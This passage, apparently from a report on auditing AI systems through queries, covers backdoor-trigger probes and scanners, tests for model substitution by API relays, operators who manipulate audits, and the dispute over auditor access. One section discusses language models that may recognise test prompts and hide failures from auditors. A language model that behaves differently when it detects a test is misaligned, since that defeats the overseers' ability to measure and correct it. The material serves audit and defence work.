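samples. If the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, γ is 0.8. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, m is about 62,000. The auditor needs that many samples from real use and the same number from the test distribution.

An auditor who has samples from real use doesn't need the probe to estimate this average. If the auditor grades the system's answers to 738 of those samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee. The probe would be useful only if it saved a lot of grading, but Srivastava's method also needs the losses on the test samples.

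The proof also appears to contain a mistake. Srivastava corrects the measured losses for the probe's errors, but the correction doesn't account for how common trigger inputs are. Suppose trigger inputs make up 5% of both samples, and the system fails on all of them and on no other inputs. The true failure rate is 5%, but with γ at 0.8 the estimate approaches −1.4% as the samples grow.

Even with a corrected formula, the auditor needs a probe that already detects the trigger, and known trigger inputs to measure the probe's sensitivity. A probe built for something related may not work. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase causes a switch from English to French. Probes trained to identify the language classified the model's internal state as English through most of its later layers, even though the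 model was about to write in French.

Some scanners look for general traces of planted triggers instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical scanner can't assume anything about the trigger or the behaviour, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally under almost all conditions. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that such models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the trigger, and that an auditor can sometimes get a model to reproduce them. It also found that when the trigger is present, these models show unusual patterns in their output probabilities and attention (the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones). An outsider could try to extract memorised examples through an interface that allows free text completion, but checking attention patterns requires access to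 the model itself.

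## Systems that change, treat the auditor differently, or open further access

Every method of finding failures through queries assumes that the auditor tests the same system that people use. But operators change their systems, sometimes without knowing it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. An operator may also show the auditor a compliant system and give everyone else a different one.

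### Checking whether the system has changed

The simplest check for change is to send a fixed set of inputs at two different times and compare the answers. The wording varies from run to run even when the system hasn't changed, so the auditor has to compare distributions of answers. A two-sample test assesses whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for language models. Their auditor asks the system to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, collects about ten continuations of each, and does the same with a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of the model that the operator claims to run, or the same system at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token, and combines the average counts into one number:

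D = (average within the reference) + (average within the system) − 2 × (average between the two).

If two continuations from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources have the same distribution, D is close to zero. To set the false-alarm rate, the auditor can pool all the continuations, shuffle them into two new groups many times and recalculate D each time. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor reports a difference only if the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

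Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that programs send queries to) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would produce one or two by chance. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were further from Meta's published weights than a different model would have been.

Later methods use shorter answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and compare the average log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 36 likely changes at six providers. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

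The 2026 paper's method needs only text output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At temperature 0, the system sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the system then returns the same token every time. The auditor finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that give different answers. This search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 cheap endpoints. The method doesn't suit interfaces that ignore the temperature setting.

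Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models, has substituted a cheaper model. They ask the system to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own favourites. A standard chi-squared test compares the picks with 1,000 stored picks from the official endpoint and gives a p-value for each of five prompts. They combine the five p-values with

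T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

One very small p-value dominates the sum, so uninformative prompts don't hide an informative one. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also covers relays that substitute another model for only some requests. Its main method fixes the number of queries in advance, but the researchers tested an e-process as an alternative.

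| Test | Queries per check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250, up to 50 tokens each | Detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time (median) |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 10, one token each | AUC of 0.92 for small changes to a model |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 15, one token each | AUC of 0.90 for small changes to a model |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 short answers | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models |
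| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 28 or 68 on average, with the e-process | Over 99% detection with 30% of requests substituted |

The AUC is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rows aren't directly comparable, because replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than a slight alteration. Gao and colleagues detected nearly every replacement by a model from another family, but only about 75% of some swaps within the Llama family. The e-process in the last row almost never raised an alarm within 200 queries when the only difference was the temperature.

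The figure from Miao and colleagues averages over 15 substitutes and one honest case, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 94%. A score above 99.5%, though, means that the test passed the honest endpoint in at least 92% of audits. Changed settings could also trigger an alarm when the model was the right one, and the test can't distinguish them from a substituted model.

Auditors who check repeatedly need a much lower false-alarm rate per check. With independent weekly checks at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. In the border-input method, if two tokens tie exactly, three requests return the same token 25% of the time. An auditor who raises an alarm only when this happens on all five prompts has a false-alarm rate of 0.25⁵, or 0.1%, yet hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints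 daily for 23 days, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to a different model.

An alarm means that the old audit may no longer apply, but not that the system has become worse. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence about any particular failure, because an operator could add a hidden instruction about weights in pounds that affects no answer to the letter "x". The auditor of the dose assistant should therefore keep the known counterexamples in the fixed set. With 100 questions in pounds before a change and 100 after, an ordinary comparison of two proportions has roughly a 70% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15%.

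The grader may change too, especially if it is a language model that another company updates. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes changes in the grader from changes in the audited system by regrading a fixed set of old answers, called anchors. Changes in the system can't affect these answers, so if their grades shift, the grader has changed. The method limits the chance of blaming the grader when only the system has changed.

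### When the operator prepares for the audit

If an audit uses a fixed set of inputs, a dishonest operator can keep the answers to those inputs the same and change all the others.

Manipulation-proof auditing, which Yan and Zhang proposed in 2022, tries to limit how much an operator can gain this way. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, describe the procedure:

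1. The operator declares the class of models it uses, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. The auditor queries the current model on a set of inputs, S.
3. The operator may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers on S. If an answer on S changed, the auditor could discover it by asking again.

The auditor chooses S so that all the models that are still possible have nearly the same value of the audited property. In the paper, this property is the difference between two groups' shares of favourable decisions.

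The method works well for a simple class. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds a threshold, and there are 1,000 possible thresholds. Ten well-chosen queries locate the threshold, so no other model in the class agrees with all ten answers. BAFA, the auditing method that searches a class of surrogates for the largest and smallest possible gap, uses the same reasoning.

If the class contains every possible way of labelling the inputs, however, an answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. Godinot and colleagues prove that the range of possible gaps is then

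2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried),

whichever inputs the auditor picks. Take a lender with 10,000 possible applicants in each group, and an auditor who queries 1,000 from each. The range is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. If the lender approves half of the queried applicants in both groups, the audit finds no gap. Afterwards the lender could approve everyone else in group A and reject everyone else in group B, for approval rates of 95% and 5%, without changing a single audited answer.

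No way of choosing queries can do better than random sampling here. Random sampling gives a good estimate of the gap on the day of the audit, but doesn't stop the lender from changing the model afterwards. Operators also lose little accuracy by using a flexible model. In Godinot's thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, making a model harder to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1% in nearly all the experiments, which covered four kinds of model and three datasets.

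A language model's answers vary, so the operator of the dose assistant can't promise to repeat each one, and the auditor could hold the operator only to a failure rate. Returning at unannounced times with fresh questions is more useful than trying to choose one perfect set, because the operator would then have to keep the compliant system running.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object to manipulation-proofness for a different reason. The set of audit inputs can become so large that it practically determines the whole model, which prevents an honest operator from updating anything. In their approach, the operator tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the audited property from the current system's answers, then looks for models in the new class with the same value.

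A "weak" audit finds one such model and a "strong" audit finds all of them. A lender with 50 candidate rules could learn which ones it can adopt without widening the approval gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class of models, but not for every infinite one. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the lender uses now. But the guarantee covers only the audited property, and it holds only if the lender chooses from the declared class.

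### What prior knowledge and cooperation add

None of this helps if the operator gives the auditor special answers during the audit itself. The auditor then needs information from somewhere else.

Godinot's thesis uses labelled data, cases where the auditor already knows the correct answer. A lender that wants to hide a gap between groups has to change some decisions during the audit. If the original decisions were accurate, the changed ones will disagree with the labels unusually often, which limits how much unfairness the lender can hide. An honest lender with an inaccurate model may also look suspicious, so the auditor has to know how accurate an honest model should be.

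This check wouldn't expose a dishonest operator of the dose assistant. The operator would hide the failures by giving the auditor correct doses, which agree with the labels.

Other people's conversations are a better source of evidence. Godinot's thesis notes that asking users for their interaction data would be easiest, but that auditors usually query the system themselves because of privacy and computing costs. Suppose volunteers and the auditor each send 20 questions in pounds. If the volunteers receive six wrong doses and the auditor none, a difference that large would arise by chance only 2% of the time. The volunteers' questions have to be comparable with the auditor's, or the difference may come from the questions.

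Several auditors can also pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals or employers that each hold a small set of sensitive records. Each one queries the system with its own records and shares only the number of queries and the number of favourable decisions for each of two groups. Adding these counts before calculating the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions gives the same result as one auditor with all the records. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps gives a different result because their records contain different mixtures of people. With 20 auditors whose records differed greatly, the middle 90% of the separate estimates covered a range of 1.81, almost the whole scale.

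When auditors pool their counts, a dishonest one can submit invented numbers. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made a system with a gap of −0.23 appear fair. Biswas and colleagues split the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries, and give less weight to anyone whose counts are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. The check relies on honest auditors drawing from the same records each round, while dishonest ones have to keep adjusting their counts to cancel the others'. Comparing auditors with each other would be less fair, since an honest hospital may have unusual patients.

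With this defence, no very or moderately unfair system passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Systems close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error can change the verdict. The dishonest auditors in these experiments didn't coordinate. The researchers also assume that the operator can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary traffic, so the method doesn't protect against an operator who recognises honest auditors' queries and answers them differently.

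### Systems that recognise a test

An auditor can receive special treatment without being identified. Miao and colleagues point out that a relay could inspect incoming prompts, recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the advertised model. The share of substituted answers would then be lower in the audit than in ordinary use. A language model might also respond differently to a prompt that resembles a test, whether or not anyone intended it to.

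The effect on a clean result is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of audit queries that the system recognises, and suppose it answers all of those correctly. If the failure rate in real use is ε, the audit measures only (1 − s)ε. After m clean answers, the rule of three gives

ε ≤ 3/[m(1 − s)].

With 1,000 clean answers and no recognition, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the system recognises half the queries as audit queries, the bound is 0.6%, and if it recognises 90%, the bound is 3%. If it recognises them all, the audit sets no bound. More queries of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the auditor doesn't know s, the share of queries the system recognises.

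Recognition affects a focused test in the same way. An auditor who sends the dose assistant 30 questions in pounds expects nine wrong doses. If the assistant recognizes 90% of test questions, the expected number falls to 0.9, and there is a 40% chance of seeing none. Any wrong dose the auditor finds is still a valid counterexample, because recognition hides failures but doesn't create them, while clean results and estimated failure rates become unreliable.

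This is the problem of hidden triggers in reverse, because the bad behaviour is triggered by the absence of any sign of a test, which is rare in an audit and common in use. Unlike with hidden triggers, the auditor can reduce the problem by making the test resemble real use. Messages from real parents, with their typing errors and irrelevant details, are better than tidy exam-style questions.

The auditor can also write the same dose problems both as natural messages and as tidy questions. If the assistant fails on 30% of the natural messages and 3% of the tidy questions, results from the tidy questions don't apply to parents. The comparison doesn't show whether the assistant recognised the tidy questions as a test or found the long messages harder to read; either might explain the gap. If the failure rates match, the assistant may still have treated both forms as tests.

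### The dispute over access

These difficulties are part of the case for giving auditors more than query access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the number of possible inputs is too large for anyone to understand a system from its outputs. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and the results depend on those guesses. Queries also don't let the auditor study a filter separately from the model. A developer who knows the tests can fix the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

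Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of further access:

- Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as token probabilities.
- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further).
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Gradients make the search for failures more efficient, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the model normally doesn't show. Training data and internal test results help the auditor decide where to look. If the developer of the dose assistant shared its hidden instructions, an outside auditor might need thousands fewer queries.

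Developers worry that white-box access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but not copy the weights. They also suggest secure rooms and legal safeguards like those auditors use in other industries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. A deployed system undeniably produced its outputs, whereas evidence from training data or code is less conclusive. The same black-box test also works on systems with completely different internals, costs less than a closer inspection, and protects trade secrets. To decide on further access, the paper suggests stating the claim as a hypothesis test and working out what evidence the test requires.

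The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that queries aren't sufficient in every context, and Casper and colleagues regard queries as useful. They disagree about how much access beyond queries a serious audit normally needs. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because audits on a large scale can't be tailored to every system. Casper and colleagues think an audit meant to provide a high level of scrutiny should come with a high level of access.

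How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on the claim. An auditor needs only a few dozen queries, and no weights, to show that the dose assistant often fails on questions in pounds. Queries alone are far too weak to support a claim that a system has no rare and dangerous behaviour, and further access helps a great deal there even if it isn't decisive. Entrants in Jane Street's contest had complete weights, but nobody fully identified two of the three main triggers.

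An auditor with white-box access also needs to know whether the inspected model is the one that people use, and can find out only by querying the public service. An auditor might study the dose assistant's weights for months and miss a faulty unit-conversion tool that the operator connected later. Cen and Alur's minimum therefore makes sense even for an auditor who has every other kind of access.

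### Counterexamples from the provider

A provider can give an auditor more than ordinary query access, but less than full access, by answering counterexample queries. The auditor states a claim or submits an input, and the provider, who can examine the system's internals and logs, returns an input that contradicts the claim or one that changes the decision, called a counterfactual. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the lender would have approved an application with a slightly higher income.

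The saving can be very large for simple models. Take a lender that approves an application x when w·x + b is positive, where w lists the weights of the features. The nearest point at which the decision changes is

x′ = x − [(w·x + b)/‖w‖²]·w.

If the decision boundary is straight, the difference between an input x and its nearest counterfactual x′ is a multiple of the model's weight vector w, so one honest answer reveals the relative weight of every feature. With 20 features and only yes-or-no decisions, the auditor would need to locate about 20 points on the boundary. Finding each to within a thousandth of the range takes ten halvings, or about 200 queries in total. This calculation depends on the straight boundary, and a single counterfactual reveals far less about a language model.

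A dishonest lender can mislead the auditor with a true counterfactual. Suppose the weights on income and age are 3 and 4, and an applicant's score is −15. The nearest boundary point is 1.8 units higher in income and 2.4 units higher in age. The lender instead reports that raising income by 5 units would be enough. The auditor can confirm this with one query just beyond the boundary, but the answer omits the effect of age. To find that effect, the auditor has to use an ordinary membership query, changing the age and checking whether the decision changes.

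For the dose assistant, the auditor could ask the operator for any question that often produces a wrong dose. If the operator supplies a question that uses pounds, about nine repeats are usually enough to confirm the failure. If the operator replies that no such question exists, the auditor can't confirm that with so few queries and has to go back to random sampling or a search. The arrangement is most useful with an honest operator that has searched properly. It can still pressure a dishonest one, because a written denial becomes evidence against the operator if somebody later finds the failure.

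### What access the law provides

The European Commission has unusually broad powers over general-purpose AI models. It can request weights and hosting infrastructure as well as API access, but Article 92 of the AI Act does not give this access to a journalist or academic acting alone.

Other laws require an audit without opening the system to everyone. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year afterwards. The employer must publish a summary, and penalties reach $1,500 per violation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to be independently audited every year, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It also gives some researchers special access to data.

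Mandatory disclosures do not replace testing. Biswas and colleagues trust only the answers that auditors collect themselves, because the information platforms publish about their own systems may be incomplete or inconsistent with what those systems do. With access to the hosting infrastructure, the Commission could also check which model produces the answers.
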